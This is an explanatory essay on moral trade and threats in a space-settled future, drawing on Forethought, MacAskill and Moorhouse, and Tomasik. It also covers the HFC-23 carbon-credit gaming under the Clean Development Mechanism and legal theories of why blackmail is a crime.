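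Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the future is before anyone sends out probes to settle it. A congress for a group of galaxies 110 million light years across would need about 110 million years for each round of decisions, and nobody could check whether members were keeping the agreement. He suggests the factions could take separate regions or send the same agreed mixture of values everywhere, which would stop any faction from taking more than its share. MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason to bargain early. Many people today might settle for terms that made them comfortable, but once they were extremely rich, they might want as many galaxies as they could get. But a small movement that expects to grow has a reason to wait. Tomasik thinks this applies to the movement to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and he wouldn't accept an early compromise that offered it too little.

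### When value rises in proportion to resources

On some moral views, twice the resources always produce twice the value. Forethought calls these views linear. The utilitarians in the Milky Way example have a linear view, but the majority doesn't, so it would give up distant galaxies for little in return. If both groups had linear views, neither would have galaxies it could give up with little loss.

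MacAskill and Moorhouse think hybrid goods would help less here, because each linear view is likely to have a very specific best use for resources, and few compromises would come close to the best on both views. Even a perfect hybrid wouldn't be worth very much. If two groups each own a galaxy, a perfect hybrid would make both galaxies fully serve both views, which only doubles the value each group had.

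People with similar values may have less to trade than people with different values. Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and nobody can worship both at once. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment.

Tomasik is more hopeful about trade between such groups, because one may need planets for their iron while another needs stars for energy. But if the groups start out equal, swapping planets for stars can't more than double what each has either. He also describes agents who would prefer to fight. If the value of a brain rises with the square of its size, a 50% chance of getting all the matter M within reach is worth M²/2, while a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4. He thinks such agents are rare.

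If the correct view is linear, its share of the future will therefore depend heavily on how much its supporters own at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess, very roughly, that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, then about one in a hundred people with linear preferences would be, and those altruists might still disagree with each other.

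Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, describes a kind of trade that works much better for linear views. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with either simulated copies of themselves or flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies at 1,000, a galaxy of anyone else's copies at 0, and a galaxy of flourishing civilisations at 1, whoever owns it. If they all act alone, they fill their galaxies with copies and score 1,000 each. If they all switch to civilisations, they score a million each.

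But each person would prefer to keep making copies while everyone else switches. Someone who did this while the other 999,999 honoured the agreement would score 1,000,999. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor had hoped that voluntary contracts could solve this, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even change their own values so that they no longer wanted the shared good and had no reason to pay for it. The three therefore favour spreading power widely under governments that can tax people to pay for the goods they vote for.

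They also consider cooperation without any contact. Someone might treat their choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere in the universe will choose. Such a person would have no reason to free-ride, because withholding resources would be evidence that the others were doing the same.

These gains depend on how many people take part and what they want. If people valued copies of themselves five billion times as much as the shared good, more than five billion people would have to take part to make the deal worthwhile. The deal also fails if people spend a fixed share of their wealth on good causes regardless of how much the money achieves, as donors today often seem to do. And the shared goal might be bad, such as punishing wrongdoers too harshly.

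### What threats could destroy

Suppose that trade succeeds so well that 98 per cent of all resources produce good at a rate of 1 per unit. The other 2 per cent go to executed threats, which produce −50 per unit. The total is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−50) = −0.02

so a future in which nearly everything goes well is slightly worse than an empty one. If executed threats produce only −1 per unit, the total is 0.96, and they hardly matter.

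More generally, if a share f of resources is used to carry out threats, and each unit used this way does w times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good, the total value is 1 − f(1 + w). The table shows the values of f at which the total falls to one half, where the future stops being mostly great, and to zero.

| Harm per unit of executed threats (w) | Share that brings the total to one half | Share that brings the total to zero |
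|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 0.98% | 1.96% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.99% |

Forethought considers the two ends of a range of views on how much bads count relative to goods. If 1 per cent of resources goes to the worst possible threats, the value of the future falls by 2 percentage points when goods and bads count equally, and becomes negative when bads count a hundred times as much.

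These calculations are optimistic because they assume that all the remaining resources produce good. If people with mistaken values controlled most of those resources and used them in worthless ways, so that only 10 per cent produced any good, threats executed with 0.2 per cent of resources, at −50 per unit, could cancel all of that good.

Several things could make w large. Many people think suffering matters more than happiness, and on some views there is a limit to how good things can get but no limit to how bad. Bad things might also take fewer resources to produce. A threatener deliberately chooses something its target finds terrible, whereas people using resources for their own purposes rarely try to produce what anyone else thinks best. By the target's standards, an executed threat might therefore be close to the worst use of resources, while most ordinary uses are far from the best.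 But if the target has a mistaken moral view, what it finds terrible may not be bad at all.

Concessions could also do a lot of damage if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, people with the correct view are less willing than others to make threats. Those people might have few resources to begin with, and a group that gave up a tenth of its remaining resources to each of 22 threateners would have less than a tenth of what it started with left to trade. This is only a conjecture, though, and people who are sure they are right may think almost any method of getting resources is justified.

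Unbreakable contracts would help Alice make her threat, just as they would help Victoria and Paul trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a group might modify itself to make a threat. For instance, it could give itself a desire to carry the threat out, and then it wouldn't need a contract.

Cooperation on moral public goods creates a similar opening for threats. Suppose each of the million galaxy owners dislikes some outcome as strongly as they like the shared good, and one of them threatens to fill a single galaxy with that outcome. This would be as bad for each of the others as losing a thousandth of the copies in their own galaxy, so together they would give up to about 1,000 galaxies to prevent it. If they couldn't act together, each would leave it to others to meet the demand. The threatener would then probably get nothing, though it might still carry out the threat. MacAskill, Davidson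 and Taylor recognise that coordination might make a group easier to threaten. They think its members would still gain overall, but that people who care most about preventing bad outcomes might lose.

### Results by type of moral view

How much executed threats matter also depends on how a moral view adds up value. On an unbounded view, the simplest of which is linear, there is no limit to how good a future can be. On a view that is bounded above, extra good things eventually add almost no value.

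A bounded view can deal with bad things in two ways. It can subtract the bads from the goods and apply the limit to what is left, which Forethought calls joint aggregation. Or it can limit the goods and the bads separately and then add the results, which is called separate aggregation. To illustrate how much the choice matters, suppose that x star systems of good things are worth x/(1 + x), so that one is worth a half and a very large number are worth nearly 1. Bad things weigh equally, so x star systems of them are worth −x/(1 + x). Now suppose people settle 10²² star systems and use 2 per cent of them to carry out threats. Under joint aggregation, a vast surplus of goods remains, so the future is worth almost 1. Under separate aggregation, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads almost −1, so the future is worth about 0.

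MacAskill and Moorhouse reach these results for a future in which different groups trade:

| Type of view | Mostly great if executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources? | Mostly great if nobody can make such threats? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, joint, bads not much heavier than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded above, joint, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded above, separate | Unlikely, and the future may well be worth less than nothing | Likely |
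| Unbounded, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, and plausible only if the view combines unusually well with others | Uncertain |
| Unbounded, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Doubtful |

A mostly great future is likely despite threats only in the top row, and Forethought finds joint aggregation hard to believe. In the example above, if each star system of executed threats cancels out 48 star systems of goods, a small surplus of goods remains, and there are so many stars that the future is worth almost 1. If it cancels out 50, the future is worth almost −1. It seems odd that such a small change could turn nearly the best future into nearly the worst. Forethought thinks the least implausible bounded views may be those that aggregate goods and bads separately and put no limit on how bad things can get, and executed threats do the most damage on these views.

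The right-hand column looks too hopeful for views with separate aggregation. Forethought itself argues that, on such a view, one star system's worth of bad things among 10²² star systems is enough to stop a future from being mostly great. The same fraction of the world's present wealth (about $400 trillion) would be four millionths of a cent. Preventing threats wouldn't be enough, because people would also have to stop nearly all the cruelty and neglect unrelated to threats. Trade could remove some of this if those responsible didn't much mind giving it up, but it would have to remove almost all of it.

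If the correct view is linear, preventing threats helps but doesn't give that view a larger share of the galaxies. Moral public goods might do so if enough people shared that view's goals.

### Would anyone carry out the threats?

Carrying out a threat usually hurts even the threatener, so well-informed agents might never do it. Alice would know whether Bob was going to give in, and would threaten him only if he was. Tomasik cites a similar observation by the political scientist James Fearon, that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement reflecting their chances of winning to a war.

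However, agents may not know each other that well. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) introduces an argument that even very capable AI systems might fail to avoid conflicts that are bad by their own standards. A threatener may not know how much the target minds the harm, or whether the target has committed to refusing. In the example of Alice and Bob, Alice's threat was worth making if she thought Bob had more than a one-in-seven chance of conceding. If she threatened many people like Bob and couldn't tell who would refuse, she could gain overall even while carrying out most of her threats.

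AI systems might be able to solve this problem by letting others inspect their programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton observe in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that earlier research on such transparent agents neglected private information, and they propose a framework in which agents can disclose it conditionally. Each agent would still need a way to check that the other agent actually runs the program it has shown. Building systems this open might also be risky in the early years of advanced AI, when several developers are competing.

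If disclosure did work, it would protect some targets better than others. Groups that had committed to refusing threats would want to prove it, and threateners would leave them alone. Threateners would infer that groups that kept quiet were likely to give in, and would target only them. Nobody would need to carry out a threat, but the groups that gave in could still lose most of what they had.

Information also comes too late if each side commits itself before learning what the other has done. Alice might bind herself to carry out her threat at the same time as Bob binds himself to refuse. Groups thousands of light years apart could easily do this, which is another reason to bargain before they spread out. Some agents may also not mind carrying out their threats, or may enjoy it, and better information about their targets would do little to restrain them.

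MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate what share of resources executed threats would use, though their argument depends heavily on it. If groups staked a tenth of all resources on threats and a fifth of those threats failed, the share would be 2 per cent, as in the earlier sum that came to −0.02. If better information cut the failure rate to one in a hundred, the share would fall to 0.1 per cent and the total would be about 0.95. So even imperfect information could prevent most of the harm from executed threats, unless the higher success rate tempted groups to make many more of them.

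### Preventing threats and keeping trade open

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if this requires significant sacrifices. They also want a small share of resources to go to people whose views are easy to satisfy, because this could give those people almost everything they want while taking very little from anyone else.

How much prevention is worth depends mainly on w. In the example with 2 per cent of resources, preventing executed threats at −1 per unit would be worth at most 4 per cent of all resources. At −50 per unit, it would be worth almost any sacrifice. Suppose the only available rule stopped all bargaining, leaving people who hold the correct view with just the 1 per cent of resources they started with. If everyone else's resources produced nothing of value, the total would be 0.01. If bads and goods weigh equally,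 this is far worse than the 0.96 achieved with bargaining, so it would be better to put up with the threats. If bads weigh fifty times as much, the total with bargaining is −0.02, so it would be slightly better to give up trade.

A law against threats might avoid that choice, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would accept one or that it would last. Forethought points out that existing law punishes threats to commit crimes and has rules for contracts signed under duress. But it doesn't forbid every demand that uses someone's distress. For example, Bob can legally tell Alice that he'll be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness upsets her. Forethought takes these gaps as a sign that the line may be very hard to draw objectively. They are only modest evidence, because no legislature has yet had to deal with threats on this scale.

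A ban could also be difficult to agree on because a group that expected to gain from threats might want compensation for giving them up, and paying it would itself be a concession. The groups would also disagree about what to ban. If the law listed forbidden outcomes, a majority might include things that a minority valued highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about this, and compare it with the bans in most rich countries on MDMA and psychedelic drugs. If the law instead forbade doing harm merely to be paid, courts would have to judge what each group would otherwise have done. Once groups had spread across many galaxies, enforcement might be impossible. Tomasik imagines every faction sending inspectors to distant galaxies, but sees little to stop the local rulers from destroying the inspectors.

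Very little public writing addresses these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely, so researchers are reluctant to circulate their work widely. In a note, they cite only two earlier discussions, a research agenda by Jesse Clifton and a proposal by Baumann for surrogate goals. They say they haven't looked closely at threats, despite the issue's importance. Their account therefore gives more reason to think that threats could matter enormously than that they will.

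In MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, MacAskill writes that the chance of partial agreement and trade makes the expected value of the future comfortably more than 1 per cent of what it could be. His own best guess, if humanity survives, is 5 to 10 per cent. But he calls it a big caveat that the first estimate leaves out s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale. Executed threats could cause such suffering.

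In the later *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader named Rafael responded to the essay's pessimism. He argued that if failed agreement and threats will probably keep people from reaching a great future, they would do better to make reliable improvements to the society they have. Moorhouse replied that aiming for a great future was meant as a rule of thumb, and that he hoped both approaches would usually lead to the same actions. For example, preventing a few people from gaining most of the power seems good on either approach. He also explained that the series left out futures worse than nothing to keep its argument focused, and that he and MacAskill didn't consider such futures very unlikely or unworthy of attention.

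Threats complicate that example. Spreading power widely makes it more likely that someone with the correct view has something to trade, and it increases the gains from moral public goods. But Moorhouse himself suggested to OscarD that the expected amount of bad things might also grow with the number of actors, since each might find its own way to produce them. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor want many people to share power under a government that can tax them, and such a government might also be able to punish threats. Millions of independent states with no common authority would find it much harder to collect taxes or punish threats.

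## Carbon credits that paid factories to destroy a gas they made

Some chemical factories produce a greenhouse gas, HFC-23, as waste. From 2005 they could earn money by destroying it, and some appear to have made more of it for that reason, like the man in Ord's example who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

HFC-23 forms when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for Teflon. Making 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 produces between 1.5 and 4 tonnes of HFC-23. According to the figure the UN used at the time, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. The main producers in rich countries had chosen to capture and burn the gas, but producers in developing countries released theirs into the air.

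The money came through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The treaty required rich countries to limit their emissions, but let them meet part of this obligation by buying credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air. The cut had to be "additional", meaning it wouldn't have happened without the scheme. Officials therefore had to decide when a factory deserved what Ord calls counterfactual trust.

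### Why the waste was worth more than the product

These are approximate figures for a factory in the scheme's early years, if a credit sold for €10:

| For each kilogram of refrigerant | |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced, at 3 per cent | 0.03 kg |
| Equivalent in carbon dioxide | 351 kg |
| Value of the credits | €3.51 |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23 | €0.09 |
| Profit from destroying it | €3.42 |
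| Wholesale price of the refrigerant | €1.60 |

The factory earned more from its waste than from its product whenever credits sold for more than about €4.80.

Researchers at the Öko-Institut, a German environmental institute, identified the danger a year before anyone received a credit. In *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*, Schneider, Graichen and Stricker (2004) calculated that once credits reached about $4, it could be profitable to build a refrigerant factory just to burn its waste, even without selling any refrigerant. They assumed that a factory would produce 4 tonnes of waste for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant.

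Making an extra tonne of HFC-23 and then burning it does little direct harm to the climate, but it earns 11,700 credits, and whoever buys them may emit another 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The CDM's Executive Board, which issued the credits, responded in 2005 with two limits, explained in the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”* (2010). A factory could claim credits on no more refrigerant than it had made in its highest-output year between 2000 and 2004. It also couldn't claim for waste above 3 per cent of that refrigerant, or above its lowest yearly ratio in that period if that was lower. New factories couldn't join. The limits still left room for abuse, since an American factory owned by DuPont had cut its waste to 1.37 per cent without payment, because waste uses up raw materials.

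### What the factories did

The legal scholar Michael Wara complained in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that almost 30 per cent of the credits on the market came from HFC-23 rather than carbon dioxide. The factories' production records were also a concern because a factory that produced more between 2002 and 2004 could later claim more credits. In those years, the factories that later joined the scheme increased their output by about 50 per cent, although analysts had predicted 33 per cent. But demand for air conditioning was growing quickly, and it is impossible to tell from the published figures whether the factories were responding to that or preparing to claim credits. A factory that expanded in 2002 to get a higher limit on its credits would also have had to guess at rules that the board didn't approve until 2005.

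Lambert Schneider, who had helped write the 2004 warning, later found better evidence by comparing how factories ran before and after they could earn credits. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request for tighter rules, gives the data from 163 monitoring reports. Before the scheme, the ratio of waste to refrigerant had varied a lot from year to year. Once the factories could earn credits, 11 of them kept it at or just above the highest ratio that earned credits.

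Two factories, one in China and one in Mexico, also had periods when they could claim no credits because they had reached their annual limit. Both made much less HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant in those periods. The Chinese factory averaged 1.1 per cent over five months, compared with a limit of 1.64 per cent. For every 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant, the difference is 54 tonnes of HFC-23, which would have earned about 630,000 credits. The factory made its usual amount of refrigerant in those months, so a change in output is unlikely to explain the drop.

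*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) concluded that the scheme's rules also seemed to determine how much refrigerant the factories made. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its limit, shut down in April 2008, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The CDM Methodologies Panel counted 12 factories that stopped at their limits.

This is weaker evidence than the change in the waste ratio. A factory that stops for a month may still make no more over the year than its customers want. Carbon Feed News (2010) carried a report in which the World Bank said the credits were "clearly not" driving demand. That could be true even if the credits affected which factories met the demand. The panel thought factories in the scheme might have taken business from newer factories outside it, which probably produced less waste.

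None of this proves that a manager ordered more waste, because the ratio also depends on the catalyst's age and how hard the factory is running, and only two factories had periods without credits. But both ran more cleanly when extra waste earned them nothing. Managers might have stopped trying to reduce waste once it became valuable. That would have the same effect on the climate as deliberately making more, and would be harder to detect than a man suddenly starting to eat meat.

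The Russian evidence is more damning. Russia took part in Joint Implementation, a similar scheme for countries with their own Kyoto targets. The host government usually approved the projects and issued the credits. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) describes a study by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss of four Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or SF₆, another powerful greenhouse gas. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three of the projects removed the safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and increased their waste to unprecedented levels. The fourth project had never had safeguards.

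At one factory, which made SF₆ for electrical equipment, waste rose from 2 per cent of the useful product to 16.9 per cent. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports Schneider's estimate that the Russian factories received between 28 and 33 million credits too many, more than half of their 54 million. Demand can't explain the extra waste, because the factories hadn't increased their useful output to match. The removal of the safeguards also suggests that somebody understood what the safeguards were preventing. However, the study doesn't identify who made the decisions, and the companies didn't answer questions from *Nature*.

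### Warnings that factories would release the gas

In November 2010 the European Commission proposed to stop accepting HFC-23 credits in the EU's carbon market. Carbon Market Watch's *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases* (2010) reports that Chen Huan, deputy director of the China CDM Fund, warned that Chinese factories might start releasing the gas again. The fund managed the proceeds of a 65 per cent tax on the factories' income from credits.

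A year later, Xie Fei, the fund's revenue director, told Bloomberg, "If there's no trading of credits, they'll stop incinerating the gases." He said that almost all the big Chinese producers had told him this. In the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's greenhouse gas vent threat in bid to extort billions*, campaigners called it blackmail and a demand for "climate ransom". In *Struggle over "super" greenhouse gas*, Xie told the journalist Meng that it "was not a threat" and that he had only passed on the companies' views.

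He had a good case for describing the factories this way. They had released the gas before anyone offered to pay them, so a factory that switched off its incinerator would only have returned to the default. It wouldn't have needed to commit itself to releasing its HFC-23, because doing so would save it about €0.17 for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, whereas Alice would lose something by hurting the animals. It would also have had no reason to keep making the extra gas that it had produced only to earn credits.

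Xie asked why a company would destroy the gas with "no carbon trading or legal requirement", but his own government could have imposed a legal requirement. It also had the money to pay for destruction, since its share of the income from the credits would have covered the cost many times over. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency told Meng that Chinese projects had generated 256 million credits, worth more than €1.6 billion even at the very low prices of late 2011, and that destroying that much gas would have cost €43.5 million.

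The agency also says that China blocked proposals to pay the actual cost of destroying HFC-23 at factories outside the scheme. This suggests the government cared more about the high price of credits than about covering the cost. But the agency was campaigning against the credits and doesn't give China's side of those talks.

### Limits, a ban and a duty

The board was slow to tighten its limits. According to Carbon Market Watch's *Trouble with HFC-23 Projects* (2009), a Swiss group called Noe21 asked for a revision in December 2007 and was still waiting 18 months later. The board did not agree to revise the rules until November 2010, after Schneider's data became public.

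Carbon Market Watch proposed paying factories for destroying waste equal to only 0.2 per cent of the refrigerant they made, however much they destroyed. At €10 a credit, they would earn about €0.23 per kilogram of refrigerant, which would cover the €0.09 cost of destruction without making the waste more valuable than the product. By 2011 the board was considering a less drastic change. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* describes a limit of 1 per cent, or perhaps 1.2 per cent for companies that also burned the waste from production lines outside the scheme. Even at 1 per cent, factories would have earned about €1.17 per kilogram of refrigerant, 13 times the cost of destruction.

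Keeping new factories out of the scheme stopped companies from building them to earn credits, but then nobody paid the new factories to burn their waste. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that China was releasing at least as much HFC-23 as it destroyed, because about half of its refrigerant production didn't qualify for credits.

The EU ban took effect in May 2013. European countries had been buying more than 80 per cent of all CDM credits, so the ban removed most of the money and most of the reason to make extra waste. But it gave factories no reason to burn the waste they still made. In *Explosion of HFC-23 super greenhouse gases is expected*, the Environmental Investigation Agency said that many Chinese and Indian factories with incinerators were releasing the gas or threatening to release it unless they got more money.

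China and India began their own programmes to cut HFC-23 emissions in 2015. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) estimated that these programmes should have reduced global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Air measurements showed that emissions had risen instead. The ban may have contributed to the rise, but so may growth in refrigerant production at factories that had never been in the scheme.

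Since 2020, a treaty requirement has replaced the payments. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone-layer treaty, requires countries to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, a December 2024 study led by Ben Adam of the University of Bristol, provides the most recent estimates from air measurements. Emissions fell from about 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to about 14,000 in 2023, still five times what countries had reported for 2021 and about twice what the 19 factories in the CDM had expected to destroy each year. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that the study traced 40 per cent of the emissions to eastern China.

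Some of the gas may come from sources other than refrigerant factories. Adam's team thought these sources explained only a small part of the gap, but was very unsure how much. The Daily Climate's *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels* attributes the gap to vague wording and weak enforcement. In September 2026 the treaty's technical panel was still advising on how to measure and verify these emissions (TEAP 2026). The amendment has done better with HFCs that companies make to sell. The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all countries have met their first targets for reducing them.

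### Did people stop making the offer?

Ord accepts that perverse incentives could destroy a significant part of the value of moral trade in some areas. He doubts they would make it harmful overall, because he expects people to stop making offers they firmly believe do harm. The EU did stop, but only eight and a half years after Schneider and his colleagues warned the board. By mid-2010, HFC-23 projects had received 52 per cent of all credits issued under the CDM.

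Former climate negotiator David Doniger said that "no one had this in mind". Economist Dean Baker replied that people had predicted this kind of gaming at the time. Whatever the negotiators foresaw in 1997, the board had a written warning, with calculations, before it issued its first credit.

Victoria would want to know if Paul was only eating meat so that she would pay him to stop, because then her money would do nothing for animals. The companies that bought HFC-23 credits had much less reason to ask, because they needed credits to comply with the law, and a credit for a false reduction counted as much as any other. The credits brought income to factories and traders, and tax revenue to the Chinese government. People who would suffer from a warmer climate had reason to object, but most of them had never heard of HFC-23. Researchers and campaigners were the ones who went through the monitoring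 reports, and they had no power to stop the payments.

Even a well-informed board might have kept paying. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, shows this with a simple game. Suppose a factory would emit 100 units without an incinerator and 10 with one, and that its owner would emit only 5 by investing in something else. The board would prefer that the owner never built the factory. But once the factory exists, issuing credits cuts emissions to 10 and refusing leaves them at 100, so the board issues them. The owner expects this and builds the factory. Announcing beforehand that it won't pay doesn't help the board, because the owner doesn't believe it.

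Calel's calculation leaves out the emissions that the credits allow. The factory receives 90 credits, which let their buyers emit 90 more units, so total emissions are 100 whether or not the board pays. A board that took this into account would lose nothing by refusing to pay. The game better describes a board that looks only at each project's own emissions, or a government that pays factories directly and doesn't use the reductions to justify emissions elsewhere.

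Calel suggests that if the board can't commit to refusing, an international fund could pay for these reductions instead, as Schneider and his colleagues proposed in 2004. If the fund paid only what it cost to burn the gas, nobody would profit from making more of it. Likewise, nobody would profit from eating more meat if a buyer paid meat-eaters just enough to make up for the inconvenience of giving it up. But sellers who have been paid 70 times their costs won't readily accept such a price, and buyers may not know the real cost.

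The CDM's HFC-23 projects may not have caused the net harm that the campaigners suggested. Without the credits, the factories would probably have released all their HFC-23. The CDM Methodologies Panel found that some factories also destroyed gas above their limits without being paid for it. These uncredited reductions may have nearly cancelled out the excess credits, leaving total emissions about the same as they would have been without the projects. If so, the main loss was money, and this case does not contradict Ord's claim.

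The Russian case is harder to reconcile with Ord's claim. Yeo reports a second study by Schneider and Kollmuss, published in 2015, which estimated that Joint Implementation as a whole may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. By then, the EU's carbon market had already used more than 560 million of the scheme's credits. If buyers learn of the harm only after they have paid, it is too late for them to withdraw the offer.

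### Changing the baseline

Paying factories to destroy HFC-23 also discouraged governments from banning its release. If the law required factories to burn the gas, burning it would no longer count as additional and would earn no credits. The board recognised this problem and in 2005 adopted rules on which laws had to be taken into account. China taxed the credits instead of passing a law that could have ended them.

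A duty to destroy the gas changes the baseline from what factories used to do to what they are required to do. A factory that burns its waste gas is then only doing its duty, so nobody owes it a reward. Making extra waste gas earns it nothing and raises its disposal costs. If the factory threatens to release the gas unless someone pays, it is threatening to break a rule and can no longer claim to be walking away from a deal. Philosophers who write about blackmail also dispute whether required conduct is the right baseline.

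All this depends on someone enforcing the duty. Factories that wanted credits had to measure their waste and let outsiders check the figures, which is how Schneider caught them. A factory with a duty but no prospect of payment is better off hiding what it releases. Governments could still pay for incinerators and inspections without paying for each tonne destroyed. China has installed incinerators with the help of UN subsidies, according to The Daily Climate.

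A duty also requires people to agree on what is wrong. Governments could agree about HFC-23 because nobody wants the gas for its own sake. Victoria can't rely on a law against eating meat, because most people don't share her view, and if they did, she wouldn't need a deal with Paul. People who disagree about meat might still agree to ban harming animals as a way to get paid to stop. But a court enforcing that ban against a farmer would have to find out why he went into farming.

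## The crime of blackmail and the line between an offer and a threat

Courts already have to examine defendants' reasons in blackmail cases. Suppose Ben discovers that Harry is cheating on his wife, and says he will tell her unless Harry pays him $10,000. Ben may lawfully tell her, and he may lawfully ask Harry for money, but in Britain and the United States it is usually a crime to demand money for keeping quiet.

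The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, explains why this is odd. People are normally allowed to threaten what they are allowed to do. A baker may threaten to keep his bread unless you pay, because he is entitled to keep it, but a robber may not threaten to shoot you, because he may not shoot you. Blackmail is an exception, and Berman thinks it raises two puzzles. The legal puzzle is why the state punishes the threat but permits the act. The moral puzzle is how it can be wrong to threaten to do something that isn't wrong. If it would be wrong to expose a gay man who has come out only to a few friends, then threatening to expose him raises only the legal puzzle. Legislators may have practical reasons, such as protecting free speech, for punishing only the threat. Ben's threat raises both puzzles, because many people think he would do nothing wrong by telling Harry's wife.

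Like the law of blackmail, a law against moral threats would have to forbid some payments for not doing something lawful and allow others, such as payments under a confidentiality agreement.

### The wording of the crime

In England, the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as making "any unwarranted demand with menaces" with a view to gain. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that he has reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are "a proper means of reinforcing the demand". Guilt therefore depends on what the accused believed. An activist who threatened to do something lawful but upsetting unless people gave money to famine relief might have a defence, if a jury accepted that he thought the threat was a proper way to raise the money.

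The Model Penal Code, a template for American states, lists particular threats and adds any threat to inflict a harm "which would not benefit the actor". Its commentary gives the example of a law professor who threatens to fail a student unless the student pays. Sachs warns against reading "harm" broadly enough to include distress, because the clause might then cover a valued employee who threatens to resign unless she gets a raise when she has no equally good job to go to.

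It also matters who speaks first. If Harry had approached Ben and offered him $10,000 to keep quiet, Ben could generally have taken the money. Sachs explains this by Ben's intentions. Knowing that Harry would hate his wife to find out had not led Ben to resolve to tell her. *The Second Paradox of Blackmail* (2015) approaches the same contrast from libertarian theory. Libertarians such as Murray Rothbard think blackmail should be legal, because the blackmailer uses no violence against anyone's person or property.

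### Why the threat might be a crime

Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Shechtman, who wrote on the economics of law, argued that blackmail wastes resources. A blackmailer might spend $200 finding a secret so that his victim will pay him $300 to keep it. The $300 only changes hands, and the $200 of work produces nothing, like the extra gas that factories made just to burn it. But a blackmailer who learns a secret by accident, as Ben might have, spends nothing to find it, and most people think he should still be punished.

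A criminal ban may even make blackmail more profitable, according to the legal scholar Joseph Isenbergh. If the law merely refused to enforce promises of silence, Harry would get little for his money, because Ben could take it and talk anyway. Once blackmail is a crime, Ben risks prison if the deal is discovered. That risk gives Harry more factual trust that Ben will keep quiet, so Ben can charge more for his silence.

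The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), classed blackmail as an unproductive exchange. On his definition, as Berman sets it out, such an exchange leaves the buyer no better off than if he had never had anything to do with the seller. If the seller only refrains from doing something, the exchange is unproductive only if he also planned to do it solely to sell his restraint. Nozick's example is close to the neighbour who wants a fee for not blocking a view of the sea. Paying him is productive only if he really wants the building that would block it.

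This fits Alice's threat to the animals well, but it doesn't explain why the state should punish anyone. Berman imagines a man who buys $16 worth of biscuits from a colleague's daughter only because refusing might hurt his reputation at work. He would rather the colleague had never mentioned them, but the colleague has done nothing criminal.

The law professor James Lindgren proposed in 1984 that a blackmailer bargains with someone else's leverage. If anyone has a claim to know about the affair, Harry's wife does, and Ben uses her claim to make money. Lindgren has conceded that it is unclear why this should be wrong. His theory also misses some cases. Berman imagines Nazis who threaten to march through Skokie, an Illinois town with many Holocaust survivors, unless the residents pay them to stay away. The marchers would be bargaining with their own legal right to march, but most people would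 still call it blackmail.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that a consistent legal code could punish a threat only if it could also forbid the threatened act, at least by letting the victim sue. Exposing a man as gay could count as an invasion of privacy, so the state may punish the threat to do it. But Feinberg thought that someone in Ben's position often has no duty either to tell the wife or to stay silent, so he concluded that adultery blackmail should be legal. The philosopher Michael Gorr called this conclusion "astonishing". Berman adds that Feinberg's demand for consistency is too strict, since a state can have good practical reasons not to punish a wrongful act.

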